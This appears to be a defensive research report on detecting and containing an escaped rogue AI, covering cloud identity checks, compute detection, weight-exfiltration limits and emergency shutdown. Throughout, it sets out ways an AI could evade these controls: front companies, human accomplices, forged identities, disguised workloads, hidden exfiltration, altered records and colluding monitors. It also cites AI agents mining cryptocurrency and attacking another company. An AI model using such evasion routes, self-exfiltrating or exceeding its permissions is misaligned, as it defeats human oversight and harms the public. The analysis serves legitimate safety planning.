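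A front company in an ordinary country would get a rogue AI past these checks, as it would past the other export rules. Under the rule, chip exporters are expected to keep records of the identity checks that foreign data centers carry out, and if a data center won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before selling. Governments could still use the same approach to make small foreign providers look for rogue AIs, since nearly all of those providers need chips from a few designers. Nvidia has already put some conditions on its sales. According to a CNBC report relayed by Mint, it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

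### One server against a frontier training run

The early proposals for identity checks focused on companies training the largest models. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the number in the October 2023 executive order. But a rogue AI could begin with a single eight-chip server, which rents for $175,000 to $280,000 a year, or $2.50 to $4 per chip-hour.

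The table compares the possible thresholds at these prices. For training, it assumes that the chips reach 30% to 50% of their peak speed.

| Who would face checks | Hardware | Rent | What a rogue AI could do without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200–5,300 H100s for a year | $70–190 million | Run any number of copies, since only training counts |
| Companies from embargoed countries, under the rule of November 2026 | 750 H100s at a time | $16–26 million a year | Run any number of copies, if its front company is from elsewhere |
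| Anyone renting eight chips | 8 H100s at a time | $175,000–280,000 a year | Run copies of a smaller model on fewer chips |

One server training nonstop would take 400 to 670 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Based on Epoch AI's projections, a threshold that high would apply to a few dozen developers at most.

A threshold of eight chips would cover far more customers. Suppose customers rent a tenth of the roughly 32 million H100e sold by mid-2026, and the average customer rents five eight-chip servers. There would then be 80,000 customers at any moment. If the average rental lasts three months, providers would check 320,000 customers a year. The true number could be several times higher or lower, but many banks have more than 320,000 customers. Even at $3,000 per check, the checks would cost about $1 billion a year, or 1.4% of the rent these customers would pay at $2.50 per chip-hour. Cost therefore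 isn't a strong argument against a low threshold.

The stronger objection is that customers can split their work into smaller rentals. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted estimated that if a customer could divide a job among ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. A rogue AI can spread its copies across an almost unlimited number of rentals. It could also do some of its work with a smaller open-weight model, on two H100s rented for $44,000 to $70,000 a year. To recognise such a customer, providers would have to compare login times, payment details and patterns of use across many accounts. Tang and Tran warn that this would mostly affect lawful users, such as university researchers and start-ups.

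### Who is behind the account?

An AI could try to pass the check by itself, using forged documents or a synthetic identity that combines real details, such as a stolen social security number, with invented ones. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that frontier models struggled with identity checks, but that result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A video call is unlikely to remain a good test as AI-generated faces and voices improve.

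An AI could also get a human to pass the check. It could hire a freelancer to open an account for what looks like a foreign start-up, or work with an accomplice who knows it is an AI. The person and their documents would then be real, and the beneficial owner might be too, if an accomplice set up the company in their own name. A provider can verify all of this without learning who is using the account.

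Requiring people to appear in person would at least force the AI to find a human for each identity, and any of these people might become suspicious or talk to the police. An AI with a hundred accounts would need many such helpers, or would have to reuse a few and make the accounts easier to connect. In-person checks would therefore hinder a large operation much more than the rental of a single server.

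### What banks have learned

Determined customers often get past banks' identity checks. A 2019 US Federal Reserve review of synthetic identity fraud cited estimates that such fraud cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016 and that traditional fraud models missed 85% to 95% of likely synthetic identities. Many of these cases involved ordinary consumer credit, where lenders check people quickly and cheaply. A cloud company could afford closer checks on a customer paying $15,000 a month, though that customer could also buy better forgeries.

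The record on money laundering looks even worse. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze well under 1%, probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Ronald Pol, who studies anti-money-laundering rules, argued in 2020 that the rules took away less than 0.1% of criminals' funds and that compliance cost over a hundred times as much as authorities recovered. These figures may understate the benefits, because they leave out crimes the rules discouraged and the fees criminals pay launderers.

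The comparison with banks is also too pessimistic about cloud providers in one respect. A launderer can move money through an account and leave within a day, but an AI running on rented chips has to keep its accounts open for months. That gives the provider many chances to notice suspicious activity, and whenever it closes an account, the AI loses the chips rented through it.

How many accounts providers would have to close depends on how much the AI earns. In the earlier model of a self-funding AI, suppose that providers close a share *q* of its servers each month before they earn anything, and that each dollar spent renting the others brings in *e* dollars. Its stock of servers then multiplies by *e*(1 − *q*) every month, so it stops growing when *q* = 1 − 1/*e*.

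| Earnings per dollar of rent | Share of servers that providers must close each month | Average life of an account |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 9% | 11 months |
| $1.50 | 33% | 3 months |
| $2.00 | 50% | 2 months |

Providers could plausibly hold back an AI that barely covers its costs, but closing a third or half of its accounts every month would be much harder. False identities also cost money. If one costs $2,000 (an illustrative figure), it adds about 2% to the rent of a server that the AI keeps for six months at the lower price, and 14% if the provider closes the account after one month. Identity checks and account closures therefore reinforce each other, because the AI has to buy a new identity after each closure.

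### Resellers and spare chips

The five companies that owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 are the easiest to regulate. If that share still held in mid-2026, everyone else owned the equivalent of about 9 million H100 chips. Much of this belongs to companies that use their own chips, but some belongs to smaller cloud companies that compete for customers and have fewer staff to check those customers.

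Resellers rent chips from a large provider and rent them out again under their own name, so the provider may see only one well-known customer. According to Tang and Tran, reports indicate that users linked to China have hidden behind intermediaries to get cloud access. The rule proposed in 2024 would have covered the foreign resellers of American companies, but not independent foreign companies with their own chips.

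Marketplaces for spare chips connect renters with thousands of owners, who may be small data centers or people with a few gaming cards. Some, such as Akash, let renters pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. It isn't obvious who should check identities, because the marketplace may own no chips and the owner may never meet the customer. The size of these markets is hard to estimate because owners constantly list and withdraw machines. The largest active decentralised training network has only about 0.003% of the 32 million H100e. If spare-chip markets offered 0.1%, that would be 32,000 H100e, equivalent to 4,000 eight-chip servers.

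A rogue AI could do a lot with even a few hundred of those servers. But many of the machines have too little memory for a frontier model, and an owner who looks at the disk might find the weights. Stricter checks at the large providers would still push some customers towards these markets, and Tang and Tran expect the checks to push others towards buying or smuggling chips.

### What identity checks do well

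KYC gives defenders control over rented chips that they don't have over chips that have been sold. Heim and Egan point out that a cloud company can see how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time, while a chip seller can't take the chip back or change how the buyer uses it. An AI that runs on rented chips is therefore easier to cut off than one with chips in a hidden warehouse, provided that someone identifies its accounts.

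Good records would also help investigators who find one of the AI's accounts look for others with the same phone number, payment card or identity document. Heim and Egan suggest that providers use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they share without showing each other their full lists. They proposed it to detect companies that split a large training run among several providers, but it could also connect a rogue AI's accounts. The AI could avoid this only by using a separate identity and source of money for each account, which would take more work and more human helpers.

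Large cloud companies commonly limit new accounts to a small number of AI chips and raise the limit when the customer asks. If every new customer stayed at 16 chips until someone had checked the business more closely, an AI would need 63 accounts to reach 1,000 chips. A single provider would notice 63 similar new customers more easily than one, though an AI could spread the accounts across many providers.

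After a known escape, governments could order every provider to recheck its chip customers within a week and suspend the ones who fail. With 80,000 customers and two hours per check, this would take 4,000 people working full time. They would probably find some of the AI's accounts, especially those it had opened in a hurry. They would miss accounts held by willing accomplices and accounts with providers in countries that refused to join, and providers would suspend some honest customers by mistake.

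## Could unauthorized AI workloads be detected?

Investigators could probably find a site with 10,000 AI chips unless its owners took great care to conceal it. They would have almost no chance of finding a single server from outside. The operator of a known data center has much better data, and software can use a chip's power draw to detect whether it is training a model. But copies of a rogue AI would be hard to distinguish this way because they do the same kind of computing as any chatbot. Checking who is using each chip at every hour may work better against an AI that steals access to chips, though it would not catch one that rents them.

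### Power draw

xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis has run about 200,000 chips on about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. Epoch AI arrives at nearly the same number for the H100, 1,453 watts, which includes the chip's share of the other computing equipment but not the cooling. At 1.5 kW per chip, 10,000 chips draw 15 MW and eight draw 12 kW.

The table compares four sizes of cluster with ordinary sites. The first three comparisons come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which assumes a slightly lower figure of 1 kW per chip.

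| Chips | Power | Ordinary users with a similar, steady load | Cooling equipment visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Paper mills, chemical plants, large university campuses | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | Chillers like those on a hospital |
| 100 | 150 kW | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a shipping container |
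| 8 | 12 kW | About ten American homes | Nothing unusual |

The electricity company is best placed to detect this signal. A data center uses nearly as much power at night as during the day, while most offices and shops use much less at night. An electricity company has few customers with a steady load of 15 MW and could visit all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW. The US government has also identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, which average 75 MW. A search for loads of 100 kW would cover millions of American businesses.

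A foreign government doesn't have the electricity company's records. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests that it could obtain them through espionage or measure activity on the grid with its own devices. Neither method would reveal a site that generates its own power.

### Heat and satellite images

Satellite images can show the equipment that cools and powers a data center's chips, though not the chips themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what analysts look for, including clusters of cooling towers with large round fans, electrical substations and rows of backup generators. Commercial images with pixels of 50 cm or smaller are sharp enough to show these features. The report concentrates on data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, which could power 33,000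 to 67,000 chips at Colossus's ratio of chips to power.

Software can find somewhat smaller sites. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, a program that searches satellite images recognised every data center above 10 MW but none of the four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate from this test that the limit of reliable detection is about 10,000 chips, or 6,700 at Colossus's power per chip. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better than one public study.

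The limit makes sense because large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and very few ordinary buildings of that size have a cooling tower. Smaller clusters use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, so sharper images wouldn't help much in finding them.

Infrared images can also help identify data centers, which may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, according to Scher and Thiergart (2025) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But they doubt that satellites could tell an AI data center from any other kind. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that even inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites, such as underwater data centers. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose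 a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could put enough chips underwater to train a frontier model. A rogue AI that only wanted to run copies of itself could do so with far fewer chips.

Finding chips may not reveal who is using them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that one Google site in Nebraska has 237 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 199,000 H100s. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as speculative.

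According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI's project to map the largest data centers had located about 15% of the world's AI chips, and its separate ownership data traced 78% to a company. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Some of these may be in small data centers that nobody has tried to find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a lot of compute.

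### Network traffic

An internet provider can see how much data a site sends and where it goes, though encryption usually hides the content. The amount of data is a poor clue, because text takes up so little. An AI copy writing 35 tokens per second, at about four bytes each, produces 140 bytes per second. At 20 copies per chip, the top of the range estimated earlier, 1,000 H100-equivalents would produce about 2.8 MB per second, roughly what one household uses to stream a film in 4K. Copies that browse the web or move large files would use more.

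Training can run with even less outside traffic, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that the owners could disconnect a training cluster from the internet entirely. A rogue AI that has to earn money or break into computers can't disconnect all of its copies.

The destination of the traffic is probably more useful than the amount. A data-center operator knows which outside computers its servers normally contact, and can investigate when a server contacts a new one. An internet provider can't easily do the same for millions of customers whose habits it doesn't know.

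### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means inferring from outside signals what kind of job a computer is running. Most of the research tries to recognise training, which repeats a distinctive cycle. For each batch of data, the chips make predictions and then calculate how to adjust the model's weights, which takes about twice as many operations. In a large run, the chips then exchange results and wait for the slowest one, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together, about once a second.

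Inference draws power less regularly than training. A chip does a lot of arithmetic while it reads a prompt, then usually draws less power while it writes the answer because it spends more time waiting for data from memory. Requests arrive and finish at different times, so the chips in a data center don't speed up and slow down together.

Cloud operators already collect some of the necessary data. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that operators could roughly sort jobs using billing data alone, and they cited a 2022 classifier that recognized different AI workloads with 95% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. They did 1,404 test runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to those in the newest data centers. Their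 classifier works without access to the customer's code, data or model.

Whoever controls a machine could falsify the readings it reports. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped their own sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter for the whole building would be enough. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, whereas electricity companies typically record a customer's use every 15 to 60 minutes.

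| Study | Measurement | Overall result | Result when the operator disguised the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip's own software | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% of other jobs mistaken for training | 95.2% accuracy on average for unfamiliar disguises, but 43–87% when the operator knew how the classifier worked |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Sensor on one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three kinds of disguise and 48–88% for a fourth, or 98% with an extra rule |
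| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter for a whole building, simulated | At least 96% caught, with 1% false alarms | 87% of the best-hidden runs caught within a day |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result. These results favour the defenders, but the same people designed both the disguises and the detectors, and a capable AI might think of better disguises. The building study also used no measurements from a real data center, and other machinery with a regular cycle could set off its detector.

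The bigger problem in detecting a rogue AI is that all three methods look for training. They might expose an AI that was training a successor on hundreds of chips. But an AI that only ran copies of itself would be doing inference, so even a perfect classifier would give it the same label as an ordinary chatbot. Light fine-tuning, which a self-improving AI might also do, was harder to detect than full training.

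### A million servers, a hundred of them rogue

Suppose someone built a detector for rogue AIs that flags 95% of the servers running one and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A country has one million servers, and a rogue AI is using 100 of them.

- The detector finds 95 of the 100 rogue servers.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent servers, or 9,999.

Suppose a detector checks a million innocent servers, raises a false alarm on 1% of them, and correctly flags 100 servers running unauthorized AI workloads. Investigators would get about 10,100 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred would be correct. At the 3.06% false-alarm rate in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, there would be about 30,600 false alerts. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one innocent server in 10,000.

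A list of 10,100 suspect servers is much shorter than a list of a million. If each check took two hours, 500 people could check them all in about a week. A government might well do this once after a known escape, but it couldn't keep up if the detector produced a new list every day. The detector would also miss five servers, which could do the work of 600 people at the earlier estimate of 120 human-equivalents per server.

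A second test could shorten the list. If it were as accurate as the first and the two tests' errors were unrelated, about 90 rogue and 100 innocent servers would fail both. But an honest customer whose computing looks suspicious is likely to fail two similar tests, so it would be better to combine different kinds of information, such as power draw and payment details.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

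Finding a hidden cluster means searching a country for undeclared chips. In a known data center, the operator has a list of the chips and can ask who is using each one.

A data center with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. The operator bills customers for some of these, assigns some to its own projects, and records the rest as idle or under repair. If a server is busy while the records list it as idle, someone is using it without permission. An AI that took over one eight-chip server would use only 0.08% of the chip-hours, but the mismatch would still show up on that server, and the operator wouldn't have to guess what a rogue AI's power draw looks like to find it.

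An outside inspector can't simply trust these records. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate that an operator could hide a great deal of work from an inspector who knows only the total power, because the energy a calculation takes depends on how the chip does it. In the worst case, the hidden work could exceed what the chips could do at full speed in the number format the operator had declared. Under the strictest conditions, which include re-running the declared work, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% of capacity. In a data center with 10,000 chips, that is still the work of about 590 chips.

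Inspectors could also check whether a chip is doing the work that the operator has declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor built from recordings of the current drawn by one chip while it read prompts, wrote answers or sat idle. The monitor flags any other activity. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of hidden training, though none of the recordings used to build it included training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, a 10,000-chip data center would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, but a rate estimated from a single alarm is very uncertain.

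The method needs recordings of every permitted job, so it suits a laboratory with a few models better than a cloud company with thousands of customers. If the operator corrupts the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training. The monitor might also miss extra copies of a model that the chip was already allowed to run, but Kimpson didn't test this. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes a similar limit for meters that inspectors could add to existing chips. The meters could measure energy use and communication between chips, but not what the chips were computing.

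Chip-hour accounting has gaps too. It would have missed the ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining, because the agent used chips assigned to its own training. It would also miss an AI that rents chips, since the records would show a paying customer. An AI with access to the records could change them. Operators could make this harder by keeping billing records, job logs and power readings on separate systems, so that the AI would have to break into all of them and make their entries match.

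### What illegal cryptocurrency mines show

Cryptocurrency mining is the best available test of how well authorities find hidden computers. Miners run machines day and night, need power and cooling, and can set up in almost any warehouse. A modern mining machine draws roughly 3 kW, and a server with eight AI chips draws about four times that.

In May 2021, police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham, expecting a cannabis farm. People had been visiting at odd hours, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 cryptocurrency-mining computers running on stolen electricity. The heat had helped lead police to the building but hadn't revealed what was producing it.

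Electricity theft has exposed far more mines. Malaysia's energy ministry reported that between 2020 and August 2025, the national electricity company found nearly 14,000 properties where people stole power for mining. The losses came to about $1.1 billion, or $80,000 per property. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an eight-chip server would use about $10,000 of electricity a year, so the average mine had stolen as much as one server would use in eight years. The company also had a reason to look for thieves, which it wouldn't have for a rogue AI that paid its electricity bills.

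China's experience suggests that authorities can miss many cryptocurrency mines, though nobody knows the number. The government cracked down on mining in mid-2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. The Centre located miners by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise, and it suspected that many had kept mining in secret all summer. Bitcoin mining worldwide used around 10 GW at the time, so 22% would be over 2 GW, enough to power more than a million AI chips.

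This comparison may be too pessimistic about detecting AI workloads. Some local officials may have tolerated the mines, and a government would presumably search harder for a rogue AI. AI chips are also scarcer than mining machines, and training a large model usually requires keeping many of them together. But an AI with 1,000 chips would use only 1.5 MW, less than a thousandth of the power that Chinese miners seem to have used after the ban.

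## Could data-center security and emergency shutdown contain it?

An AI that runs only on its developer's chips is the easiest to contain. Strict limits on outgoing data could give the developer several days to notice that a model is copying its weights out. Containment would be much harder if the AI had copies on other people's machines, and the worldwide emergency measures that researchers have studied would probably fail. Even after a successful shutdown, people would have to find and destroy the stored copies of the AI's weights before they could safely turn the machines back on.

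### Keeping the weights in

A language model only produces text, so to leave a data center it needs a tool that runs commands for it, access to a machine that can read the weight file, and a connection to an outside computer. Weight security is meant to deny these to anyone unauthorized, human or AI.

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies, for a report on protecting model weights. The report sorts defences into five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker they would probably stop. SL1 keeps out amateurs, and SL3 keeps out cybercrime gangs and disloyal insiders. SL4 should hold against most standard operations by the world's best hacking organisations, such as those of leading states, and SL5 should hold against most of their top-priority operations.

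RAND concentrates on model weights because a thief who steals them gets a trained model without paying for the training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4. The weights file is so large that stealing it means transferring several terabytes, which is hard to hide. Most programs that use the weights don't need to read the whole file, so a company can keep the weights behind an interface that runs the model but doesn't let anyone copy them.

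These levels describe defences against human thieves. A model that works inside the company is already past the outer defences, may know the company's code well, and can have thousands of copies working on an escape at once. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, says that nobody has written a comparable framework for models that copy themselves to outside computers.

Companies don't publish their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, the frontier companies are at roughly SL3 and have adopted a few SL4 measures. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for instance, describes limits on outgoing data and a rule that only approved programs may run on its machines. But Anthropic enforces the data limits in its network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

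Anthropic also had several lapses in the spring of 2026. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Unauthorised use is much less serious than theft of a model's weights, but a company that can't control who uses its most sensitive model may have little control over the model in other ways. Work on the highest security level is at an earlier stage. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, which is building prototypes for a standard that companies could adopt.

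### How long a copy takes to leave

The time a model needs to copy its weights out depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = file size in bits / connection speed in bits per second

Kimi K2.6's 4-bit weights take up 500 GB. A 1 Gbit/s connection can transfer them in about 67 minutes. Limiting the connection to 10 Mbit/s would lengthen that to about 4.6 days.

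| Weights | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 GB (one trillion parameters at 4 bits) | 67 minutes | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 TB (one trillion parameters at 8 bits) | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 5 TB (ten trillion parameters at 4 bits) | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |

A limit of 10 Mbit/s would be practical for a model that only the company's own staff use. Each copy writes about 140 bytes of text per second, so 10 Mbit/s is enough for about 9,000 copies. A model that serves the public needs far more bandwidth. OpenAI's systems may have produced 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025, which is at most 7 Gbit/s of text. If an AI could hide its weights in 1% of that traffic, it could send out 500 GB in about 16 hours.

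Other reasons to start with internal models are that they include the most capable systems and versions without safeguards, and that outsiders hardly examine them, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out.

A speed limit only helps if someone notices the transfer in time. If the developer took 10 days to notice, as companies typically do with intruders, the limit for a 500 GB file would have to be below 4.6 Mbit/s. A developer that watches its weight servers for any large transfer should notice much sooner, and could stop the copy long before it was complete.

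An AI could also shorten the transfer by quantizing its weights further, or by splitting them across several connections, each with its own limit. A human accomplice could carry the file out on a portable drive. According to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some researchers still keep weights on their laptops, where the data center's limits don't apply.

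### When the AI doesn't have to leave

Limits on outgoing data depend on the AI not controlling the network. If it writes the firewall rules or manages the servers, it could raise the limit and delete the evidence. Companies may also want AI systems to check their internal models for danger, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that the checking models might collude with the ones they check.

Gruetzemacher proposes relying on physical constraints that no amount of intelligence can get around. Governments would require all large power plants and grids to have a human-operated switch that hackers can't bypass, and two people would have to authenticate in person before anyone could restart the power. A data center could have the same arrangement. An AI could still persuade the people in charge not to use the switch, or keep them from realising that they should.

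The AI may also have no reason to leave the data center, since it would probably find far fewer chips outside. Security that keeps the weights inside would not stop an AI from attacking another company while running on its developer's chips, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, or from quietly using those chips for its own research.

Such an AI could also send out what it had learned. Research insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread over code, documents and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal them, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen is sometimes enough. A 100-page training recipe is less than a megabyte, so it would pass through a 10 Mbit/s connection in under a second. The recipient would still need the chips to use it.

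### The self-exfiltration window

If a capable model does copy itself out of the data center, a short period follows that Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window". The AI is operating independently but hasn't yet spread to enough machines to survive losing some of them. It still depends on chips and connections that investigators could identify, so shutting it down would be relatively easy.

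He doesn't estimate how long the window lasts, but it could be less than a day. If each copy of a 500 GB model takes 67 minutes to send another over a 1 Gbit/s connection, and every new copy immediately starts doing the same, the number of copies doubles every 67 minutes and passes 1,000 after about 11 hours. The AI would probably run out of suitable servers well before that, but a dozen copies in different countries might be enough to close the window. The developer's speed limit delays only the first copy, because it doesn't apply to connections between outside machines.

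Gruetzemacher's framework covers incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. It divides the response to a hostile AI into three classes.

| Class | What authorities may disrupt | Measures against a hostile AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Closer monitoring, isolating the affected systems, sending in a defensive AI | Does nothing about copies elsewhere |
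| 1 | Cloud regions, networks, robots | Denying compute, cutting network connections, coordinating with other countries | The AI may be on consumer devices that authorities can't easily reach |
| 2 | Power and industrial production | Shutting down critical infrastructure | Could harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care |

Compute denial belongs to Class 1. Authorities might order cloud companies to switch off clusters or whole regions. Orders to the five largest owners would reach most of the world's AI compute, but a rogue AI that needed only 1,000 H100e could look for that compute among the other owners. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to call for switching off just two or three data centers, because the AI will either be in one place or have spread so far that the response has to be much larger.

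He suggests that authorities move up a class when the damage from the incident exceeds the damage the stronger measures would do. This is a sensible way to avoid overreacting, but authorities would have to count the damage they expect as well as the damage already done. During the self-exfiltration window, the AI may have done almost no harm, and that is when a shutdown would do the least damage and be most effective.

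For accidents, such as agents that set each other off faster than people can intervene, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic "circuit breakers". Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have similar emergency shutdowns. If the breaker fails, it should disconnect the system by default. He mostly reserves deliberate, step-by-step escalation for hostile AIs, because they adapt and people can't quickly undo the stronger steps. An automatic cutoff still seems right for a hostile AI inside a single data center. A false alarm there would lose the developer some hours of computing, while waiting for a meeting might leave no time to contain the AI.

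### Who would give the order?

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that governments and companies had no shared definition of losing control of an AI, no shared list of warning signs, and no agreement on what should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They want developers to write and practise escalation procedures, and governments to protect whistleblowers and share information about who has how much compute.

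Companies have since published fuller safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these have "weak teeth" and sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. That may be the most serious omission, because the chance to contain an escaped AI could be lost within hours.

RAND has also run an exercise to explore how American officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from the spring of 2025. The 50 participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president. Seventeen participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

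In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. The participants wanted military moves in Asia if it was China, but wanted to work with China to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they didn't think the United States could do both. They identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised.

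In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world. All four groups wanted to fight back, and their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down machines that the AI might control, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do so. It had no list of what to unplug first, and it would have needed the cooperation of many companies, some of them foreign. All four also wanted a back channel to China and thought the two governments should set it up before any crisis.

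Some participants in every run wanted AI development to continue so the country could build AI for its own cyber defence. That conflicts with denying compute to the attacker, unless the government can switch off some data centers and trust the others.

Two-hour exercises with an invented scenario can't show how well a real response would work. The designers had the agents spread before anyone identified them, so the participants never had a chance to act during the self-exfiltration window. The participants' difficulty in identifying the attacker is more informative, because a real government would face the same problem and might also need days to solve it.

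### Worldwide measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At the peak field strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even one centimetre of wire picks up 500 volts, which could destroy small components. A pulse can reach more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 square kilometres get more than 75% of the peak strength. Covering the contiguous United States, which is about 8 million square kilometres, at that strength would take about 80 explosions. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100.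 Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

The chips might survive the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centers often have well-shielded walls. The power grid is probably more vulnerable than the chips, so an AI with its own generators might withstand the attack better than hospitals would. Other nuclear powers also could not tell the explosions from the start of a nuclear war, unless the United States had convinced them beforehand that it was not starting one.

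The second measure is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer describes three ways to try.

- The largest network companies could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. Most of the internet would become unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States.
- Governments could take over the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses in advance.
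- People could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite connections would remain.

A partial internet shutdown would hinder the AI's copying much more than its coordination. Over a remaining connection of 1 Mbit/s, copying a 500 GB model would take 46 days, but the same connection could carry the text of about 900 running copies. Even a full shutdown would not take any chips away from the AI. Copies on hidden servers would keep running, while the people hunting them would have to work without the internet.

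The third measure is to use other AI systems, and one version would literally deny the rogue AI compute. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would break into computers and use up their processing power, leaving little for the rogue AI or the computers' owners. Defenders would also need a way to turn the vermin off afterwards, which the rogue AI might discover and use. A "hunter/killer" AI would instead look for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to gather hardware where it could. But restrictions tight enough to keep people in control of the hunter might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

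Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is reliable, though he thinks AI tools are relatively more promising, if still highly speculative. His conclusion applies to measures that one country takes alone, without preparation, against an AI that is already everywhere. He left out more limited steps such as cutting power to data centers, which he thinks would be better wherever authorities know the targets. Governments that had planned together would also have more options.

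### Copies that nobody is running

Containment stops an AI from operating but doesn't remove it. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a second stage, "threat neutralization", before authorities lift any restrictions. Without this stage, the danger returns nearly as large as before, and the AI has learned how people respond.

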